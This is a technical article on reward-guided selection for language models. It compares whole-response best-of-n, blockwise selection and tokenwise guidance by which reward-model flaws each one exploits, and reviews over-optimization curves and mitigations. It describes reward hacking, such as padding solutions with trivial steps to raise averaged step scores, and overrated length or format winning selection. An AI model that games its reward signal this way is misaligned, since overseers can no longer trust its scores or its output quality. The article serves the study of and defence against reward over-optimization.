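# Selecting by Token, Block or Whole Response: How the Unit of Selection Changes Which Reward-Model Flaws Are Exploited

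## Reward models, selection and the three units of choice

Reward-guided selection is a way to improve a language model's output without retraining the model. The language model produces several candidate pieces of text, a second model scores each one, and the system keeps the highest-scoring piece or makes high-scoring pieces more likely. A piece can be a whole response, a block of text, a reasoning step, or a single token (a word or word fragment). Engineers use the technique to make chatbots more helpful, avoid harmful answers, and improve accuracy in mathematics and programming. The scoring model is a learned approximation, so it makes errors. Strong selection for high scores tends to exploit those errors, and the size of the piece affects which errors it exploits and how soon.

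Given the prompt and the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The system draws one, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response can still be very improbable even if every token in it is an ordinary choice. The unmodified model that supplies these probabilities is called the reference model.

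### How a reward model learns, and where its errors count

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. In the usual construction, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, engineers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a score at the last token, and train it on pairs of finished responses to the same prompt, with a label for the response that a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model converts two scores into the probability that people prefer response A to response B, which is 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 2 and 1 predict a 73% preference for A, as do scores of 12 and 11. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the choices people made.

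The resulting score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for what people want. Checking whether quality really rose requires a better measure, called the gold reward. Human judgment could serve this purpose, but it is expensive to collect in bulk. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Over-optimization occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, and the next section gives the curves they measured. Because their gold reward is itself a learned model, the method can detect where a proxy departs from it but not the errors the two share.

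An error in the reward model matters only if it changes which response is selected. Suppose a reward model gives an absurdly high score to a bad reply that the reference model writes once in 10,000 attempts. The chance of drawing that reply at least once is 0.16% with 16 samples and 63% with 10,000. If the reward model instead scores a bad reply even lower than it deserves, the mistake doesn't matter however many samples are drawn. Accuracy on ordinary pairs of responses is therefore a poor guide to the model's accuracy at the very top of a ranking.

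A similar result holds when engineers train the language model against the reward model instead of choosing among its samples. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model with a single prompt that errors on initially improbable outputs barely alter the course of training. But the longer the run, the less probable an output must initially be for its error to stay negligible, and this threshold falls exponentially. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation for failures under strong optimization, which is that it moves outputs into regions the reward model's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

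### Three procedures on one prompt

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) sorts selection methods by whether they act on whole responses, segments or tokens. For an example of each, suppose the prompt is "Will this paper get accepted?", which *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses in its illustrations, and the reward model gives high scores to positive sentiment.

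In best-of-n with n = 4, the reference model writes four complete replies. One might predict acceptance, another might hedge, and two might predict rejection. The reward model scores all four, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

Blockwise best-of-K selects earlier and more often than whole-response best-of-K. The reference model generates K = 4 continuations of M = 4 tokens each, such as "The reviews were very" and "Probably not, since". The system keeps the highest-scoring block, discards the other three, and samples four new continuations of the text kept so far. It repeats this until a kept block contains the end marker. It never returns to a discarded block, even one that might have led to a better response.

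Tokenwise guidance adjusts the probability of each possible next token instead of generating rival passages. At each position, the system multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by e^(w × score), where w sets the strength of the guidance and the score is that of the text so far with the token added. It then rescales the results to sum to one and draws a token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives this general form. If "Sadly" has probability 0.6 and score 0, and "Happily" has probability 0.4 and score 1, then w = 1 raises the probability of "Happily" to 0.64.

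### Scoring text that is not finished

Blockwise selection and tokenwise guidance both have to score fragments such as "The reviews were very", which could end well or badly. Mudgal and colleagues use the value function, which is the expected reward of the finished response if the reference model writes the rest. If 70% of the completions of a fragment score 0.9 and the other 30% score 0.1, its value is 0.66. A model that estimates this value is called a prefix scorer. One way to train it is to generate many complete responses with the reference model, score them, and train the prefix scorer to predict the final score from every earlier point in each response.

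Nikulkov (2026) points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the value of a partial response depends on which model writes the continuation. In blockwise selection, the later blocks are also selected, so the reference model's average completion is no longer quite the right forecast.

Tokenwise guidance and whole-response selection can favor different responses even when the value function is perfect. Suppose that the reference model picks opening A or opening B with equal probability. A always leads to a reward of 0.5, while B leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both openings have a value of 0.5, so tokenwise guidance picks each half the time, however large w is, and returns the response that scores 1 at most half the time. Best-of-4 returns that response 68% of the time. If the score of 1 is a mistake, whole-response selection returns the wrongly scored response more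 often in this example, even though the prefix scorer has made no error.

Work on mathematics and programming commonly distinguishes outcome reward models, which score a whole solution, from process reward models (PRMs), which score each step separately. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats this as a difference in granularity. A step score can mean two things. In Lambert's account, the labels mark whether a step is correct, incorrect or neutral, and not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. In *FunPRM* (2026), the score is the likelihood that a partial solution will end in a correct answer, and the training targets come from sampling completions and counting the correct ones. This score is a value function with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A step that is true but useless scores well under Lambert's definition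 but may score zero under *FunPRM*'s.

### Measuring how far selection moves the output

Selection changes the distribution of outputs, and the standard measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability after selection to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the selected outputs. If the reference model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and "yes" has the higher score, best-of-2 returns "yes" three times in four. The divergence is then 0.75 × log(1.5) + 0.25 × log(0.5), or about 0.13 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

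Many papers compute the divergence of best-of-n from the formula log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.19 nats for n = 2. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In the yes-or-no example, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula gives about 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is close to the true divergence when every possible response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to repeat. This condition plausibly holds for an essay but fails for "What is the capital of France?", one of the prompts tested in the paper. Blockwise selection has a similar bound, which grows with the number of blocks.

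For a given divergence from the reference model, the highest expected reward comes from the tilted distribution, which multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales. A smaller β gives a stronger tilt. Beirami and colleagues use a toy model with three replies whose probabilities, from worst to best, are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the replies score 0, 1 and 2 and β is 1, the tilted probabilities are 0.11, 0.61 and 0.28. The mean score rises from 0.80 to 1.16, with a divergence of 0.18 nats. Best-of-2 on the same model reaches a mean of 1.10 with a divergence of 0.14 nats, where a tilt of equal divergence would reach 1.12. Because the results are so close, a line of theory that *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) builds on treats best-of-n as approximate sampling from the tilted distribution. These scores are all proxy rewards. If the third reply is actually bad and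 its score of 2 is an error, the tilt makes that reply nearly three times as frequent.

### Four kinds of flaw

The most familiar reward-model errors occur in scoring finished responses. A reward model may overrate length, an authoritative tone or tidy formatting because these features correlated with human approval in its training data. Such errors can affect every unit of selection, since a prefix scorer that learns to predict a flawed final score also learns the flaw.

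Best-of-n scores only complete responses, so it avoids the separate errors that reward models make on unfinished text. These errors are large for ordinary reward models. Nikulkov trained standard reward models from seven base models and tested them on pairs of responses. They picked the better response 84 to 94% of the time from the full text but only 48 to 60% of the time from the first half, where guessing would give 50%. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, found that reward models scored the opening of the preferred response above that of its rival in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50. Some of this error is unavoidable, because five tokens are rarely enough to tell which response will turn out better, but training can remove much of it. When Nikulkov added training that pushed the score at every token toward the final score, the largest model's accuracy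 on half-responses rose from 60.1 to 88.9%, with no loss on full ones.

Some errors are too small to notice in any one choice but build up over a response, so the number of choices matters as much as the size of each error. If a scorer's slight bias toward a certain style raises the odds of the favored token by 5% at each position, then over 200 positions the odds of a text that takes the favored option every time, relative to one that never does, rise by a factor of about 17,000.

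Finally, some errors arise from where one unit ends and the next begins. A four-token block that stops at "The reviewers were not" seems negative, but the next words may be "only satisfied but delighted". Boundaries can also distort the overall score when steps are scored separately. *FunPRM* describes the usual practice of averaging a solution's step scores. A solution with steps at 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 averages 0.70, and adding six trivial steps at 1.0 raises the average to 0.88 without fixing the bad step. This padding is possible when the language model writes its own step separators, but not when blocks have a fixed length.

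### Equal candidates, equal divergence, equal compute

Which unit exploits flaws fastest depends on what a comparison holds fixed. For example, if a reply has four blocks and the reference model writes each one, given those before it, with probability 0.1, the whole reply appears on average once in 10,000 attempts. Best-of-16 over whole replies will almost never sample it. Blockwise best-of-16 samples the first block with probability 0.81 and produces all four with probability 0.44, provided the scorer ranks the right block first each time. Both procedures generate about the same number of tokens. With equal numbers of candidates, blockwise selection is therefore a much stronger search, whether it finds an excellent reply or a scoring error. Tokenwise guidance can't be matched this way because it has a strength setting rather than a number of candidates.

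At equal divergence, blockwise selection can lose much of that advantage because it has to use a smaller K to stay as close to the reference model. When Mudgal and colleagues used reply length as the reward, blockwise selection with K = 6 gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. But best-of-K stayed ahead at equal divergence when they selected for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Which of two methods for selecting whole responses looks better can depend on whether they are compared at equal compute or at equal distance from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with "rewind-and-repeat", which draws whole responses until one passes a score threshold. If one response in ten passes, rewind-and-repeat needs ten samples on average, moves 2.30 nats from the reference model, and beats a fresh reference response 95% of the time, as scored by the proxy. Best-of-10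 uses the same compute on average, but it moves only about 1.40 nats and wins at most 91% of the time. If best-of-n is also allowed to move 2.30 nats, n can rise to 26, for a win rate of about 96%.

Compute is an ambiguous measure for comparing units of selection. Blockwise selection and best-of-K have similar throughput at the same K, but with blockwise selection the user waits for only M tokens before the first text appears. Tokenwise guidance generates a single response but requires a score at every token.

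Divergence is also a doubtful measure of how much optimization different methods have applied. Gao and colleagues advise against using it for this comparison because a change unrelated to the reward can add divergence without affecting the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n, but the two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy reward.

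## Choosing among whole responses: the best-of-n over-optimization curves

Best-of-n chooses once, among finished responses, so it is the simplest setting for measuring how selection exploits a reward model's errors. The standard measurements come from the gold-reward experiments of Gao and colleagues. Most of their runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter reference model built on GPT-3 and prompts covering a broad range of written instructions. They shifted the scores so that the reference model averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the reference model's average.

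They sampled up to 60,000 responses per prompt, or about 10 nats by the usual formula. They chose their equation for the gold reward when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or 5.9 nats, and it then predicted the results at larger n well. This is stronger evidence for the equation than a good fit to data they already had.

### The two curves and their coefficients

Both of their equations use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. R is the gain in gold reward:

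- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own values of α and β. For best-of-n, α is the initial slope, the gold reward gained per unit of d while selection is weak, and β sets how fast that slope falls as d grows. The slope is α − 2βd, so the curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak.

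Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gold reward then peaks at 1, at a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. It returns to zero at 16 nats, or 24 million samples. A better reward model that lowers β to 0.2 raises the peak to 1.25, but reaching it takes about 1,400 samples. Each further nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7, so best-of-n over-optimizes slowly, and fully exploiting a better reward model takes many more samples.

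For reinforcement learning, the penalty grows with log d instead of d, and the peak lies where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues note that this equation probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. *Direct alignment* methods train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning equation fits them well, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold measure. But a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the exact form may not mean much.

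Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, choosing the highest proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise. When both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy score is a rise in the gold score. This kind of noise reduces α, but it can't make the curve turn down. A downturn requires errors that get worse at the extremes. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind account for most of β, which fell smoothly as they increased the proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

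The size of the reference model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. They tried only these two sizes, but the result suggests that the reward model largely determines where the peak lies.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also print the responses that best-of-n returned to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of only 12 million parameters:

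| n | Response returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | a remark about stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n selects the right answer at n = 10 but not at larger n. The gold reward model is also wrong here. It scores the pothole above the sponge, so the curves would count the last step as an improvement.

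### How much optimization the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did little better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled this gap with larger models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts.

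For each proxy, the highest gold reward at any n grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which rises by only 40% when the data grow 500-fold. This fit was very close for the smallest proxy (R² of 0.992), though the plain logarithm fit almost as well (0.990). The square root was more clearly the better fit for the two larger proxies.

Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. In a simplified model where rewards are normally distributed, they prove that the gain is at most σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}). Here σ is the spread of the gold rewards, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is smaller than the data term, log(1 + 2pM), stronger selection can still help. Once K passes it, the comparisons can't support any further gain, and more selection only risks exploiting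 errors. The divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same scaling held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, so it doesn't depend on picking a single winner. They did not test the scaling on human preferences or on a language model trained against the proxy.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more divergence

Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference model, so its divergence from that model can't exceed log n. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats. In reinforcement learning, changes accumulate because each update starts from the model the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty on divergence, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

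Much of that movement may have nothing to do with the reward. Suppose a model makes ten independent stylistic choices in each response, such as "do not" or "don't", with both options equally likely, and training happens to make it always pick the same option for each choice. Quality is unchanged, but the divergence rises by 6.9 nats, more than the total for best-of-1,000. This is why Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by divergence. At equal divergence, reinforcement learning looks slower than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to damage it.

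The two methods look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward, but they still differ. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n for the same gold reward, but it reached a higher gold peak. A penalty on divergence didn't help in these experiments, because it just stopped the run earlier along the same curve of gold reward against divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

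### What n samples can reach

However bad the reward model is, best-of-n returns a given kind of response with probability at most nq, where q is the probability that the reference model produces that kind. A reward model might give an enormous score to a meaningless ten-token string. If the reference model would write each token with probability 1%, the string has probability 10^−20, and even best-of-60,000 will in practice never return it. A method that selects token by token can raise each of those ten 1% probabilities separately.

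Best-of-n therefore protects strongly against bizarre text that happens to score well. It also avoids the errors that come from scoring unfinished text or from repeating a small bias over many choices. It doesn't protect against overrated features that the reference model produces routinely, such as padding, because even a small sample will contain them. Other flaws show up once in a hundred or once in ten thousand responses, and a larger n makes the rarer ones more likely to appear among the samples.

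The same limit applies to good responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, where they define *coverage* by comparing the reference model with a better target distribution of responses. The coverage coefficient C is the ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the target's responses. If 5% of the reference model's answers are correct and the target is only those correct answers, C is 20. A high C means that good responses are rare and take many samples to find.

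They measure the reward model's error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and gold reward over the reference model's own responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that best-of-n falls short of the target by at most

C/n + √n × ε.

The first term is the risk of never sampling a good response, and it shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk of selecting a response that the reward model overrates. Best-of-n makes each response at most n times as likely, so it can raise the reward model's mean squared error by at most a factor of n, and its typical error by at most √n.

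The second term also shows that the most harmful flaw depends on n. Suppose two reward models both have ε = 0.01, so they score the same on a test of ordinary responses. The first model's whole error comes from one response in 10,000 that it overrates by the full 1 point. This hardly matters at n = 100 but causes a large loss at n = 10,000. The second model's whole error comes from one response in 100 that it overrates by 0.1. This already causes some loss at n = 100, but the loss can never exceed 0.1.

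Changing the prompt can get around poor coverage, unlike drawing more samples from the same prompt. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* that every parallel sampling method needs a minimum number of samples, set by coverage. They then put high-scoring answers back into the context before sampling again. In their model, the training text mixes several styles of answer, and a good example in the context makes the style that produced it more likely. Their proof assumes that the reward function gives its top score to the best answer. With a flawed reward model, the same feedback could presumably make a rare error more common, which would weaken best-of-n's main protection.

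### Finding the point to stop

If the gold reward rises and then falls, the simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call this best setting the *hacking threshold*. They compare over-optimization to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value the most.

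Their analysis replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the reference model's responses. Best-of-n picks percentile u with density n × u^(n−1), which concentrates near 1 as n grows. For a given n, the expected gold reward then depends only on the average gold reward at each percentile. Suppose the gold reward equals u up to the 99th percentile and is zero above it. The expected gold reward is 0.49 for a single sample, peaks at 0.81 near n = 10, and falls to 0.36 at n = 100, so one bad response in a hundred is enough to produce the familiar curve.

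Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, as n grows, the expected gold reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. They call this the "inevitability of reward hacking", but the theorem also allows steady improvement, steady decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded gold reward. Suppose the gold reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and above the 99.9th, and 0 elsewhere. The expected gold reward then rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 50, and rises again to 0.99 at n = 5,000. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if the gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

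That condition matters because their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for a single turning point. It uses a sample of responses with both proxy and gold scores to solve for the n at which the expected gold reward stops rising. They tested it with small proxies of 44 million parameters on 800 prompts, with 12,600 responses to each. Where over-optimization occurred, HedgeTune found the peak in gold reward. Where the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best choice was not to select at all. The main objection is that HedgeTune needs gold scores for calibration. It also sets one value of n for many prompts, although the safe value can differ between prompts.

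*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that uses only the proxy scores. The paper models best-of-n on problems with checkable answers as a competition between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Correct answers score higher on average, but an incorrect answer has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 4, against 0.13% for a correct one, so the top-scoring answer tends to be incorrect when n is large. The stopping rule estimates this risk from the shape of the score distribution. It assumes that the scores separate into correct and incorrect groups, and it may fail when incorrect answers score higher on average, which is when a warning would be most useful.

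### Softening the choice

*Soft best-of-n* also draws n responses but doesn't always return the highest-scoring one. It picks each with probability proportional to e^(s × score), where s sets how strongly it favors high scores. At s = 0 all n responses are equally likely, and as s grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) prove that for scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most log(n / (1 + (n−1)e^−s)). With s = 2, this bound is 1.99 nats at n = 1,000 and never exceeds 2 for any n, while the divergence for ordinary best-of-1,000 can reach 5.9 nats. Smoothing therefore limits how strong selection can become as n grows. Aminian and colleagues conclude from their theory and experiments that smoothing helps most when the proxy is poor.

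Khalaf and colleagues tested the benefit on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy exact except in its top 5% of scores, where they reversed its relation to the gold reward. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with the ideal smoothing strength earned about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n. As before, finding that strength required gold scores. Smoothing also lowers the advantage of deserved and mistaken high scores alike, so it loses some real quality whenever the proxy is right.

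*Best-of-Poisson* avoids tuning both n and s. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, generates that many responses, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. At equal expected proxy reward, its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the theoretical minimum, which the tilted distribution achieves. It follows the proxy almost perfectly, so it also over-optimizes if the average number of samples is too high.

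### Pessimism about rare responses

Huang and colleagues achieve the same separation differently. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, uses n samples to estimate a cutoff score and gives no weight to responses below it. Above the cutoff, a response's weight rises linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as in a tilted distribution. The algorithm then goes through candidates one by one, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. A setting β limits how much more likely any response can become. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.05, the limit is roughly 20-fold, however many samples the algorithm draws.

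They prove that this achieves the best possible dependence on coverage and reward error, while best-of-n sometimes can't, even with the ideal n. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the pessimistic method falls short of the target by about 0.04 and best-of-n by about 0.13. The difference arises when some good responses are much rarer than the average coverage implies. Best-of-n then needs a larger n to find them, which exposes it to more errors.

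The experiments show a smaller advantage for the pessimistic method. With Phi-3-Mini as the reference model, 8,192 samples and a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.6% relative to the reference model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the pessimistic method 12.4%. Huang and colleagues say many of the differences are not statistically significant. They suggest that tasks with right-or-wrong answers are an easy case in which best-of-n is already close to optimal. The comparison also favors their method, because they chose the best β for it but left best-of-n at 8,192 samples.

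### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this kind of pessimism is too conservative. It restrains all unusual responses alike, including good ones that the reward model scores correctly, and seldom beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Their alternative, *caution*, adjusts each response's score separately.

One method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses from the reference model. The network is less accurate on unfamiliar text, so its error measures how unusual a response is. The method subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward and returns the response with the highest adjusted score. Training the network requires prompts but no human labels.

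They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 samples, after training the network only on GSM8K problems. BigBench-Hard, the last benchmark below, is mostly not mathematical. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
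| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removes most of the decline and improves on the best result from the reward alone. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and returning the most typical response works better still.

Part of the penalty's gain may come from enforcing a format, which would matter less in open-ended writing. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000. The solution worked through the problem in numbered steps but ignored the required format for the final answer, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th to first.

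A network that reproduced the activations more accurately gave slightly worse results, apparently because it was also accurate on unfamiliar text. The proof that caution beats best-of-n covers only a simplified linear model. The penalty also works only if the flaw is unusual. If the reward model overrates a habit that appears in most of the reference model's responses, such as needless length, the network learns to treat that habit as normal and the penalty doesn't correct the error.

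## The same selection budget spent on responses, blocks or tokens

Best-of-16 on a 128-token response samples 2,048 tokens from the reference model and makes one choice. The same 2,048 tokens can instead supply 16 candidates for each of eight 16-token blocks, or for each of 128 single tokens. The number of choices rises from 1 to 8 to 128, and the number of texts to score rises from 16 to 128 to 2,048.

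### How far each procedure can move the output

Beirami and colleagues prove a bound on the divergence of blockwise selection in an appendix to their paper. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its blocks, each given the text before it, so the divergences of the separate choices also add up. A choice among K candidates contributes at most log K − (K−1)/K, the same formula as for best-of-n. The divergence of the whole response is therefore at most

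(expected number of blocks) × (log K − (K−1)/K).

With 16 candidates, each choice contributes at most 1.84 nats. It also makes any given block at most 16 times as likely as before, and these factors multiply over the response:

| Unit of selection | Choices | Divergence, at most | Rise in any response's probability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 1 | 1.8 nats | 16-fold |
| Block of 16 tokens | 8 | 14.7 nats | 4.3 billion-fold |
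| Single token | 128 | 235 nats | about 10^154-fold |

Choosing among 16 candidate blocks at each of eight positions allows 16^8, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Beirami and colleagues describe blockwise selection as effectively scoring an exponentially large number of complete responses. If the blocks are independent and the total score is the sum of their scores, keeping the best candidate at each position gives the best of all 4.3 billion combinations, although the reference model generates only 128 blocks. In real text, each block depends on the one before it. Blockwise selection doesn't generate continuations of the discarded candidates, so it may miss the best combination.

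The bound holds for any scorer. One that assigned each possible block a fixed random number would move the output just as far without improving it.

### Why the bound is loosest for short units

The formula overstates the divergence when candidates repeat, as in the earlier yes-or-no example, where the true figure can't exceed 0.69 nats but the formula gives 1.84 for 16 candidates. Choices between single tokens are often at least this limited. After "the United States of", nearly all 16 candidates will be "America", and choosing among identical candidates changes nothing.

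Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2K(K−1) times the probability that two independent candidates are identical, or 480 times that probability for K = 16. Two 128-token responses to an open-ended prompt are almost never identical, so 1.84 nats is practically exact for them. With single tokens, identical draws are so common that the bound is too loose to be useful.

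Suppose that every position in a response offers two equally likely tokens and that no two texts have the same score. A 16-token block then has 65,536 equally likely versions, and the bound of 14.7 nats for eight blocks is correct to within 0.06 nats. For single tokens, the bound is 235 nats but the true divergence is 88.7. Selecting by token therefore moves the output six times as far as selecting by block, not sixteen times as the bounds would imply. Tokenwise selection returns the same response, out of 2^128 possible ones, more than 99% of the time, so no procedure could move the output any further in this example.

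A graph that plots reward against the formula instead of the true divergence therefore makes short units look less efficient than they are.

### When the unit makes no difference

Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, compare selection by small and large units in a deliberately simple model. A response consists of m symbols that the model draws independently. Each symbol has its own score between 0 and 1, and the response's score is the average of these. Verdun and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption is true of language models. (They call selection among whole sequences "blockwise" and selection among small pieces "symbolwise".)

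Because the score is an average over symbols, the tilting factor e^(score/β) is a product of m smaller factors, one per symbol. Tilting whole responses with strength β is therefore identical to tilting each symbol separately with strength mβ. Both procedures produce each response with the same probability, so they have the same reward and divergence and exploit any error in the scores equally often.

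Real text has memory, which makes the equivalence harder to achieve. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, study text in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text and the total score is a sum of local scores. They show that the tilted distribution over whole responses still breaks down into a series of token choices, but each choice needs a look-ahead factor. The weight of a candidate token is the product of three things:

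- its probability under the reference model
- e^(its own score/β)
- the average of e^(sum of all later scores/β), over the reference model's possible continuations

The look-ahead factor differs from the value function, which averages the later scores themselves. In the earlier example, where opening A always leads to a reward of 0.5 and opening B leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability, guidance based on the value function chooses each opening half the time. With β = 0.25, the look-ahead factor is 7.4 for A and 27.8 for B, so exact token-by-token tilting chooses B 79% of the time. It returns the response that scores 1 about 78% of the time, exactly as often as tilting over whole responses does, so if that score is a mistake, both procedures exploit it equally often.

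The unit of selection has no effect of its own when the tilting is exact. It matters in practice because real systems choose among a limited number of candidates and score unfinished text imperfectly.

### What a limited number of candidates can reach

The average of many independent scores tends to stay close to its mean. In the model of Verdun and colleagues, where a response's score is the average of m independent scores, the probability that a response scores ε or more above the mean is at most e^(−2mε²). The number of samples that best-of-n needs for a given gain therefore grows exponentially with response length.

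For example, suppose each symbol scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. Keeping the better of two candidates for each symbol raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.75, whatever the length. The reference model would write a 128-symbol response with an average score of 0.75 less than once in 8.9 million attempts. For a response twice as long, it would do so less than once in about 79 trillion attempts, which is the square of the first figure.

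This is consistent with *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024), which proves for the same kind of model that best-of-n on whole responses approaches the tilted distribution as responses get longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the proof to text with memory. In both proofs, n grows as e^(mδ), where m is the response length in tokens and δ is the divergence per token. Even 0.1 nats per token over 128 tokens requires about 360,000 samples. Whole-response selection can therefore reach the same outputs as tilting, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with length. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the difference between the two distributions, divided by the length, shrinks to zero, which does not by itself rule out a large total difference.

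Verdun and colleagues show that for soft best-of-n, too, the number of samples that guarantees a close match to a given tilt per symbol grows exponentially with length. Selecting by symbol avoids this growth but requires a score for every candidate symbol, which they note can be impractical when the reward model takes a lot of compute to run.

### An illustration with eight blocks

This example uses invented numbers to show how the theory works. Suppose a response has eight blocks whose scores are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The response's score is the sum of the block scores, so it has a variance of 8 and a standard deviation of about 2.83.

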